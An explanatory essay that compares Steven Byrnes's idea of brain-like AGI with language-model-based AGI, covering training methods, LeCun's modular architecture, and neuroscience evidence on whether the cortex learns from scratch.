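# What separates brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI, and whether the distinction holds

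## How language models and reward-driven learners are trained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out and do the full range of things that people and whole societies can, from learning an unfamiliar job to founding a company or opening a new branch of science. Researchers disagree about what kind of system will achieve this. On the language-model route, developers train a network to predict text, then add further training, software tools and memory. On the brain-like route, AGI would run on algorithms that share the human brain's main principles of learning and motivation, whether engineers copy those principles from neuroscience or reinvent them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is the most prominent person who expects AGI to come by the brain-like route.

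Brain-like AGI and language-model-based AGI both learn, so telling them apart requires looking at how they learn. Most of the vocabulary comes from two kinds of training: adjusting a network to predict text and adjusting a system to collect reward.

### What counts as AGI

The field has no agreed line between AGI and lesser AI, and no generally accepted test for AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI was already here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man offered a definition or a test. One candidate test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goals and rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard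 software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning state between requests, so its score depended heavily on how the surrounding software handled memory. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Definitions of AGI also differ. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on most economic tasks but, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Expert surveys have commonly asked about machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a psychology-based definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system can meet one of these definitions and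 fail another, as happened in 2023, when a research team saw "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the debate over GPT-4 largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that made it AGI.

In September 2026, the journalist Musser reported the same split in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because generality and level of skill are separate scales. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first. His objection is more about how a system learns than what it can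 do, as is much of the case for a separate brain-like route.

### Learning to predict text

A neural network consists of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training changes them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, defines learning as the updating of weights. This strict definition excludes the way a language model can adapt to what a user types without any change to its weights.

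In predictive pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this with the token that really came next and computes a loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be only 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the average loss is

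L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

An optimiser calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss L, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of text. Lowering L is equivalent to raising the probability that the network assigns to the text as a whole, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) classifies this procedure as behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning (training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour). Here, that behaviour is human writing. Generating text then requires only a simple loop, in which software draws a next token according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. If the network predicts human writing well, its output will resemble human writing.

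Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. According to Musser, this is why Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language can lead to general ability in these models. People are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still be able to do maths or play chess.

Most large language models use a network design called the transformer. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into each list, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The final layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also read out the numbers at any layer, and they use these intermediate values to compare language models with recordings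 from human brains.

The context window is the amount of text the network can take in at once, including the user's request, the model's own earlier output and any documents that other software has fetched. Transformer puts the largest at one to two million tokens. A model can learn a new word, a file format or the rules of an invented game from the text in this window alone. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights.

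### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has no recorded text to copy. A learner finds itself in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a number r, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually with some randomness in it, by which it picks actions in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. What counts is reward over the long run, so the theory works with the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

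G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy, so it takes into account future rewards as well as the immediate one.

A learner could improve its forecasts by waiting until an episode is over and adding up what it got. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step from state s to state s′, the learner holds a slightly better-informed estimate of what s was worth: the reward that just arrived, plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. The gap between this estimate and the old forecast is the temporal-difference error:

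δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A game-playing program might value its position at 0.5, then make a move that earns a reward of 1 and leads to a position it values at 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the error δ is 1 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.86, so the old value was much too low. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises V(s) by a tenth of the error, from 0.5 to 0.586. Without the reward, δ would have been −0.14 and V(s) would have dropped a little. Over many games, the corrections spread to earlier positions, because a position that leads to a newly valuable one becomes valuable too.

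An agent needs more than value estimates to choose actions. In an actor-critic design, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates value. In a common version, the error δ trains both. A positive error raises the critic's estimate for the state and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. The design includes a critic because learning from raw returns is noisy. Murphy explains that comparing each outcome with a forecast reduces the variance in policy updates that would otherwise slow learning.

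The learning described so far is model-free, meaning it can work without any knowledge of why an action leads to reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns which state tends to follow each action and what reward comes with it, and uses this knowledge to plan. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a paper on food choice, gives the example of someone who stops at the same coffee shop on the way to work every day, probably out of habit built up by past rewards. If the shop is closed for maintenance one morning, the habit doesn't help, but a person with a mental model of the options can work out that making coffee at home will do, without needing several failed trips to learn it.

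*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* draws the same contrast: a learner with a model can simulate the consequences of an action before taking it, and can absorb a new fact without much fresh experience. Using the model takes more computation at the moment of choice. Model-based methods appeal to engineers mainly because model-free methods may need a very large number of trials, which is a problem when real-world trials are expensive. This distinction is separate from the one between actor and critic, so a system can have an actor, a critic and a model of the world all at once.

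### How developers combine the two in 2026

A frontier language model goes through both kinds of training. The leading companies keep many details private, so the clearest public information comes from open models and technical reports.

Pretraining comes first, and developers now often choose some of its material with the later stages in mind. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists a "mid-training" step meant to prepare the network for reinforcement learning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares a base model from the Qwen family with a version of the AliceAI model that had trained on hard reasoning problems but not on records of tool use. After the same follow-up training, the AliceAI version did substantially worse on most tests of agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools). Adding tool-use records to its pretraining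 closed much of the gap, made the later reinforcement learning more stable, and raised the performance that the model reached through it.

A language model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt, but the continuation may not be a helpful answer. Developers usually fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human or AI judgements. People or a language model compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they pick, and its predictions serve as the reward. One reason to use comparisons rather than more demonstrations is that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

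Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows this stage or runs alongside it. An automatic check supplies the reward, for example by testing whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. The theory of states and actions carries over with little change. In Murphy's formulation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the "world" responds by appending that token to the text. The reward is zero until the answer is complete. When the model also uses tools, the world does more than append the model's token, because the tools' results are added to the text too.

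*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a run of this kind. The prompts came from 14 environments with automatic checks, including coding, tool use and search. The researchers kept only prompts on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because a prompt that always gives the same result provides no training signal. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no critic network and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same prompt. If 4 of the 16 succeed, a successful attempt has a reward of 1 against an average of 0.2 for the other fifteen, so its advantage is 0.8 and training makes its tokens more likely. A failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.27, and training makes its tokens less likely. Every token in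 an attempt gets the same credit, including tokens that didn't help. Murphy calls this statistically quite inefficient, but a critic for a large language model roughly doubles the time and memory that training takes.

The run compared two starting points, one with an extra midtraining stage and one without. The midtrained model earned slightly more reward (0.308 against 0.295), gave answers that were 12% shorter, and made formatting errors about a tenth as often. These gains are modest and come from a short run of 20 updates, but they are in the same direction as the AliceAI result.

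In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew attention to the question of how much of a model's final ability comes from reward and how much it already had from pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the model by applying GRPO to a strong pretrained model, using maths and coding problems with known answers. During training it wrote longer and longer chains of reasoning and began to go back over its own steps. Murphy reports a general consensus that the pretraining data already contained such patterns and that reinforcement learning amplified them. In one experiment, the same kind of training on a model without those patterns failed to produce them. But reward can in principle take a model past the people it first imitated, because a check on the final answer can reward a correct solution that no human has written down.

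A language model's weights stop changing once it is deployed. Praising an answer does not change them, as Transformer points out, and a chatbot that seems to remember someone is looking up notes in a separate database. Developers connect the network to software that runs web searches, executes code, retrieves documents and feeds the results back into the context window. Some products run several "agents" at once, which are often the same network given different instructions.

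Byrnes and others who treat the brain-like route as separate point to four features. Learning from scratch means starting with random or empty contents, so a system's outputs become useful only after it has learned. Online lifelong learning means that the learner continually changes in lasting ways while it acts, with no separate training phase. Model-based reinforcement learning means learning how the world responds to actions and using that knowledge to plan how to get reward. An innate reward module is a built-in part that computes the reward and does not have to be learned from scratch.

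## How the brain-like route has been defined

Byrnes gives his own definition of brain-like AGI in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he published in early 2022 and last revised in June 2026. He imagines researchers writing code with algorithmic ingredients similar to whatever in the human brain and its surroundings gives people general intelligence. Whether the ingredients are copied or reinvented, the code can then do the intelligent things people do "for the same underlying reasons". This definition does not mention the four features.

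Under this definition, a system must have ingredients similar to the brain's, reach a certain level of ability, and have that ability because of those ingredients. A mouse's brain has many of the ingredients but doesn't qualify because it lacks the ability. A language model might one day reach that level without the ingredients, and it wouldn't qualify either.

Byrnes's definition leaves out much of the brain. Some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold down jobs, and others are highly intelligent despite lifelong paralysis or having no sense of smell. Byrnes concludes that AGI probably doesn't need the brain parts involved, and he expects engineers to leave out whatever they can. He also doesn't require simulated neurons, consciousness or a design process that resembles evolution. People would write the learning rules as ordinary code, which he compares loosely to the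 genome, and learning would fill in the rest, perhaps trillions of adjustable numbers.

A brain-like AGI doesn't need human motives either. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. The system resembles the brain in having this slot and in how it learns from it. An AGI rewarded only for raising a company's share price could therefore be brain-like in his sense, and he expects "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

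### Why loss functions count and circuits don't

A reader with a background in computational neuroscience asked Byrnes which systems he counted as brain-like. The reader's examples were predictive coding networks, in which layers pass each other the errors in their predictions, and neural Turing machines, which have a separate memory they can read and write. Byrnes replied that these differences were at too low a level to matter much for safety, citing a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr.

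Marr held that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels, and his standard example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, because that is how shops work out what a customer owes. At the algorithmic level, it follows a procedure, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or a chip.

Byrnes places his series mostly at the computational level, where he is much more interested in what loss function a system minimises than in how it minimises it. Engineers can train the same neural Turing machine on correct answers or on rewards, and he thinks this choice and the way they calculate the reward matter a great deal for safety. For example, a chess program gets good at winning or losing depending on which is rewarded, whatever network it uses. He also has a strategic reason to avoid the details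 of the cortex, which he thinks would help people build AGI far more than they would help make it safe.

Another reader pointed out that this hadn't really answered the question. Byrnes agreed and gave a shorter test, writing that the biggest single factor is probably whether the algorithm is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. If so, there is a good chance that some of his series applies, and otherwise it probably doesn't. He wouldn't promise more than that because the label covers a very large and varied family of algorithms.

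He uses "model-based reinforcement learning" in a fairly minimal sense. A system qualifies if it learns from surprises and from reward, and uses its predictions to decide what to do. For example, it might stay out of a lake because it predicts that jumping in will leave it cold, and it dislikes being cold.

The kind of network hardly matters on this test. A transformer trained only to predict text fails because it has no reward and no critic, but it could pass if engineers made it part of an actor-critic system that learned the consequences of its actions and used that knowledge to plan.

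But Byrnes also makes claims that the computational level can't support. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as running a very different learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He guesses that AGI built on it could learn from scratch to human level, at human speed, on something like one consumer gaming GPU. This is a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, because two systems can share a loss function and still differ enormously in how much computation they need. The view that reward matters most for safety gives no reason to think that the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from all others.

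### The deleted list

Byrnes used to be more specific about what was new. Some people object that brains already work on much the same principles as today's popular machine learning. His reply, which was still in the July 2024 revision of the post, sorted the ingredients of brain-like AGI by how common they were:

| In popular machine learning | Byrnes's examples |
| --- | --- |
| Universal | Learning algorithms; distributed representations (concepts stored as patterns across many units) |
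| In some algorithms but not others | Reinforcement learning; predictive learning; explicit planning |
| Mostly or totally absent | "Thoughts" that blend immediate actions, predictions and flexible plans inside a model of the world |

Most of the case for novelty depended on the bottom row. Byrnes's example was the thought "I'm going to the store". Someone thinking this is already getting up, expects the store to be open, expects to have milk by the evening, and can change the plan if the road is closed. He added that the world model behind the thought must support reasoning about causes, what would have happened otherwise, and one's own thinking.

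A reader suggested that chain-of-thought planning, in which a language-model agent writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts, might qualify. The suggestion is reasonable, because the written steps can include an action, a prediction and a conditional plan. For example, a coding agent may write that it will run the tests now, that they will probably fail because a file is missing, and that if they do, it will restore the file before doing anything else.

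Byrnes thanked the reader and deleted the whole passage. He said he still believed something like it was true, but it would take some work to pin down and wasn't very relevant to the post. The post's changelog has a March 2026 entry for making this reply more concise, so he very likely deleted the passage then. He conceded that his wording was not good enough to keep, but not that language-model agents have the missing ingredient.

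In the new version, he grants that some of his assumptions also apply to existing algorithms, but says that the parts and their connections together form an AI architecture that nobody has invented yet.

I think there is a real point here about combinations.

 

A list of a learning system's parts is a poor guide to how much is left to invent, because the connections between the parts matter too. A world model is of little use for planning if nothing ranks the futures it predicts, and a planner will repeat its mistakes if unexpected outcomes never update the model it plans with. The same was true of aeroplanes, since wings, engines and propellers all existed before anyone had flown one. Byrnes also uses early flight as an analogy, noting that the Wright brothers took inspiration from soaring birds, left out the flapping, and used propellers like those on airships.

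The change also makes the claim harder to test. Anyone could compare the old list with a working system, and a reader did. No single ability in a language model could count against the new claim, because the package might still be incomplete. Every existing system fails to match the package, whatever it can do, because the package is described as not yet invented. A future candidate would also be hard to check. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that the dozens of theories about its layers disagree with one another. To make the claim testable, he would have to name the connections that matter. His lake example names one, the link from prediction to choice, and the four features can serve as a partial description of the rest.

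In the July 2024 text, Byrnes also conceded that if deep neural networks turned out to be incapable of things that intelligence needs, somebody would probably glue on other components that could do them. People could then have a "pointless semantic debate" about whether the result was still "prosaic" AGI, his term for AGI that resembles today's leading deep-learning systems. He edited that reply in June 2026, after writing in the January announcement of his revisions that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are "profoundly different algorithm classes". The two statements are compatible if the added components provide either most of the system's capability or very little of it. They are harder to reconcile in the case a classification most needs to handle, where both parts of the system matter.

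### Ability by definition

Byrnes writes that brain-like algorithms are "by definition" capable of every intelligent behaviour that people and societies are capable of, and so can definitely reach AGI. This is true only because his definition includes that ability. If engineers built a system with all the right ingredients and it never became more capable than a mouse, it would not count as brain-like AGI.

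The language-model route, by contrast, is defined by how developers build the system, whether or not the result reaches AGI. If language models stall, that is evidence against the route, but supporters of a stalled brain-inspired project can say that it wasn't brain-like enough. A fair comparison has to define both routes by their methods, without assuming that either will succeed.

His definition of AGI also excludes today's language models, listing them alongside toddlers and chimpanzees as examples of what AGI is not. He does give an argument for this exclusion. In the post since January 2026, he has argued that people can found a company and build it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, while language models fall far short of doing this without human help. Because this is a claim about performance, a better model could overturn it.

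Byrnes also gives a non-circular argument for the brain-like route in *Foom & Doom 1*. The human brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets. This is strong evidence that a fairly compact learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show which ingredients are responsible or whether a different algorithm could do the same.

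The table applies the four features to four cases, including chimpanzees, which are a useful check on the features. The rows for humans and chimpanzees follow Byrnes's account of the brain. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and video games by planning with a model it had learned.

| | Learns from scratch | Keeps learning while it acts | Model-based reinforcement learning | Innate reward module | AGI, by Byrnes's definition |
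| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult human | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Only during training | Yes | Yes, the game's score | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Not in its weights | Disputed | Disputed | No |

If chimpanzees have all four features but are not generally intelligent in Byrnes's sense, the features together are not sufficient for AGI. Something else must also be needed, perhaps a larger cortex, language, or generations of accumulated culture. Byrnes could reply that the difference is mostly one of scale, but then the brain-like route depends on scale too.

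The table also shows that learning from scratch does not separate the two routes. Byrnes's standard example is any machine-learning algorithm that starts from random weights, as language models do. Learning from scratch matters to his argument because of what it implies about the brain.

### LeCun's architecture

The closest relative of Byrnes's package comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module measures the agent's discomfort, which LeCun calls energy, as the sum of two terms:

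energy(s) = intrinsic cost(s) + critic(s)

The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training does not change it. It covers the equivalents of pain and hunger and could include drives such as curiosity. The critic learns from stored episodes to predict future intrinsic cost.

To choose an action, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module gives each state a score, called its energy. Suppose a robot car considers taking an icy bend at speed, and the predicted energies are 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0, the last for a skid, which add up to 5.3. Braking first gives 0.3 at each step, for a total of 0.9. This plan has the lower total, so the car carries out its first action, braking, and then plans again. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate which small change to its plan would lower the total instead of searching by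 trial and error.

If the sign of the cost is reversed, LeCun's architecture closely resembles an innate reward module, a critic and a planner with a world model. Byrnes acknowledges the similarity in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), writing that he and LeCun share many assumptions about what such AI will look like. He objects that LeCun describes only vaguely an intrinsic cost that would make the system kind or controllable.

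LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, while Byrnes counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn and puts the source of reward in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They also differ on culture. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on LeCun's approach, culture and social norms influence the agent by changing the critic. Byrnes stresses that people absorb culture selectively, because innate social drives make them want to be like some people and unlike others.

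LeCun judges how brain-like a system is mainly by how efficiently it learns. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives his favourite comparison: a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while autonomous driving systems needed millions of simulated trials and still drove less reliably. A system could have all six modules of his design and still fall short of this standard if it learned less efficiently than an animal. The design was also far from complete, and open questions included how to train the critic and how to build the configurator.

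Language models have a place in LeCun's picture of the brain, though a small one. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) says that they at best approximate Wernicke's and Broca's areas, two regions involved in language, and asks what corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. He also gives a mathematical argument against them. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

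P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The second assumption is false for models that go back over their reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do, so the argument doesn't show that long answers must fail.

LeCun's prediction is narrower than Byrnes's. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. Byrnes rules out more, including language models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and elaborate surrounding software. If a language model with an added world model and planner reached AGI, that would disprove Byrnes's prediction but not necessarily LeCun's.

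### Neuroscience as inspiration, and brain emulation

Researchers in NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI, tend to treat likeness to the brain as a source of ideas rather than a category of machine. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. They reasoned that a method engineers already have is more likely to be a useful part of general intelligence if the brain turns out to use it. They too set aside biological hardware and cited Marr, but they kept both his computational and algorithmic levels. Their approach does not exclude language models, which can borrow from neuroscience too.

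Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in a 2023 paper on NeuroAI. It compares how well artificial and living animals move about and cope with the physical world. A text-only model would fail this test, and Byrnes's AGI might too, because he thinks AGI doesn't need a whole body. He cites the author Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who was paralysed throughout his life.

Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* sorts AGI projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce. One kind tries to simulate the brain's structure as faithfully as possible. The most extreme version is whole brain emulation, which would scan a particular brain and run a simulation of it. Byrnes says emulation is definitely not what he means by brain-like AGI. A working emulation would start with a particular person's memories and desires, because it would copy the results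 of a lifetime's learning. Brain-like AGI in his sense copies the learning algorithm instead, so it starts with almost no knowledge and develops its desires from whatever reward its programmers chose.

### A strict definition or a cluster of features

Every member of a category must meet a necessary condition, while meeting a sufficient condition is enough by itself to qualify. Some categories have neither kind of condition and are clusters, whose members share many typical features, none of which is essential. A case can be more or less typical of a cluster.

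Byrnes's full definition is strict: a system must have the ability because it has the ingredients. The whole-package version is also strict, although the package's exact contents aren't specified. Under his shorter, looser test, actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning is close to a necessary condition for his safety work to apply, but meeting it makes the work relevant only to some degree. His forecast is looser still, since he thinks it is well over 50% likely that people will eventually build AGI "sufficiently" brain-like for the series to be very relevant, which doesn't require the whole package.

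The choice between a strict definition and a cluster definition matters most for a hybrid system, which has a pretrained language model at its core and some of the four features added. A strict definition excludes a system that plans, learns continually and pursues a built-in reward if it lacks the remaining feature, while a cluster definition counts it as partly brain-like, and more so with each feature it gains. The cluster definition suits Byrnes's purpose better because the dangers he worries about come from particular features, above all from pursuing a reward, and a system can pose those dangers without having all four. It also lets researchers examine the features one at a time, in brains and in machines, without first knowing the brain's whole algorithm.

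## Whether the human brain learns from scratch

Neuroscience bears more directly on learning from scratch than on any other feature of the brain-like route. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes claims that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch within a person's lifetime. By this he means that the signals from these regions at first help the person no more often than random signals would. He compares the regions to an empty flash drive, which can't return any information until someone saves some on it.

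The regions are the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet, in which Byrnes includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, and he thinks its circuits work from birth. The first version of his post put the Learning Subsystem at 96% of the brain's volume. He lowered the figure in 2024 after deciding that he had overclaimed about two smaller structures, the thalamus and the pallidum.

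In the next post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains why the brain needs two sets of sensory circuits on this account. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a diving bird, and the mouse brainstem has a detector for such shapes that connects directly to an escape circuit. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome could not have wired the escape response to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which neurons there will come to represent birds. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own simple vision, and it also sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

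Byrnes admits that this sounds like the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added newer layers to a reptile brain. His account has no such layers, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems.

### Why plasticity is not enough

Plasticity is the capacity for lasting change under particular conditions, and nearly all brain tissue has some. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens when the animal wins fights, and a mouse that keeps winning becomes more aggressive. Byrnes treats this as a single adjustable number attached to a behaviour that the genome had already laid out. Learning from scratch may adjust millions of numbers, none of them useful at the start. So the abundant evidence that the cortex is plastic does not confirm his hypothesis, nor does plasticity in the hypothalamus refute it.

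The hypothesis also allows genes to supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and learning rates that change with age. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit it. Engineers similarly build structure into an image network when they design it to detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. This design helps the network learn quickly, but the network still can't recognise anything while its weights are random.

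An animal can even learn from scratch what is ordinarily called an instinct. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't contain instructions for singing one. Every bird of the species would still learn to sing properly through trial and error.

### One sheet, many jobs

The cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet its structure is fairly regular throughout. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex begins as an undifferentiated layered sheet. Gradients of signalling molecules and gene-regulating proteins then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form smaller units within them, such as the patches of a rodent's cortex that each serve one whisker.

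Byrnes strongly believes that the whole cortex runs more or less one algorithm. Learning would then explain how one algorithm does so many jobs, much as one transformer design can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. He also points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. The intermediate forms could be useful if both types run the same algorithm with different settings, but not if they run unrelated algorithms.

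A neuroscientist who commented on the post objected that cortical regions differ in how they develop as well as in thickness. Byrnes classes such differences as settings, which is reasonable but makes uniformity hard to disprove. Even if the cortex is uniform, it may not learn from scratch, because the same modestly useful circuit could be built in everywhere, such as one that picks out edges and boundaries in whatever signal arrives. Uniformity is evidence against innate knowledge of specific subjects in specific places, but it doesn't rule out a general head start.

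Some experiments on this question gave one part of the cortex the input that normally goes to another. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the normal input to the hearing section of the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, and destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the hearing section, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

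Once the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them stripes at various angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron prefers edges at a certain angle. Neurons with the same preference cluster in patches, and the patches meet at "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle rotates. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets had also developed patches and pinwheels, and its neurons were as sharply tuned as those of a normal visual cortex. Its map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. Its sideways connections had also shifted towards the visual pattern without fully reaching it. In two normal ferrets, the auditory cortex did not respond to the stripes.

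*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to report whether a stimulus was a light or a sound. The ferrets identified lights correctly while relying mainly on the rewired pathway, and they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept the result but deny that the area took on a new function. They argue that detecting a light needs only a generic operation that the primary sensory areas share. In their view, the cortex can't take on unrelated functions at any age, and experience only fine-tunes an organisation that genes largely determine.

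This is a good objection to the popular idea that any piece of cortex can do anything, but a weaker one to Byrnes's view, because he expects the same operation throughout the cortex. He and they would disagree about what the shared circuit is like before any input reaches it. A learning rule acting on random connections could produce orientation tuning once visual signals arrived, but so could a ready-made circuit that responds to edges in any signal. The researchers imaged adult ferrets, so their results fit both explanations. The experiments do show that input shapes the cortex a great deal, and the missing pinwheels show that the tissue limits how far input can shape it.

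Similar wiring also occurs in nature. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* reports that in mole rats, which are naturally blind, fibres of the hearing pathway connect to the visual part of the thalamus.

### Before the eyes open

Recordings from animals with no visual experience test more directly how the visual cortex is organized before it learns from sight. The neuroscientist who challenged Byrnes on uniformity pointed out that when experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed from birth, its visual cortex still has neurons tuned to orientation. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that ocular dominance columns, strips of visual cortex that each respond mainly to one eye, can form even when the retina has sent no input since early in development.

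Byrnes allows for some of this in a footnote, where he suggests that the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth could serve as fake sensory data for the cortex to practise on. This is plausible, but it also makes his hypothesis hard to refute with evidence from newborns, because almost any structure present at birth might result from learning in the womb.

Columns that form without a retina are harder to explain this way. Byrnes could say that they are part of the brain's architecture, which he accepts genes can specify, or attribute them to spontaneous activity elsewhere in the brain. A cleaner test would silence neural activity throughout development and then check whether the cortex's first outputs were useful to the animal.

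The neuroscientist also asked what "initialised" could mean in a brain. A programmer sets a network's initial weights before training starts, whereas in a brain, growth, spontaneous activity and learning overlap for months. The distinction between architecture and weights also blurs, since a missing connection is the same as a weight of zero. Byrnes asked in reply whether code that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The neuroscientist still thought evolution had given the real cortex some shortcuts, but agreed that such code might, which matters more for building AGI than the dispute about brains.

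### What a small genome can build

The size of the genome sets a firm limit on innate wiring. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, works it out for a human brain with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits:

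2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

A list of every connection in the human brain would be roughly 600,000 times too long to fit in the human genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. The genome therefore has to encode rules for growing connections. For a worm with 302 neurons, the list would fit, and the wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

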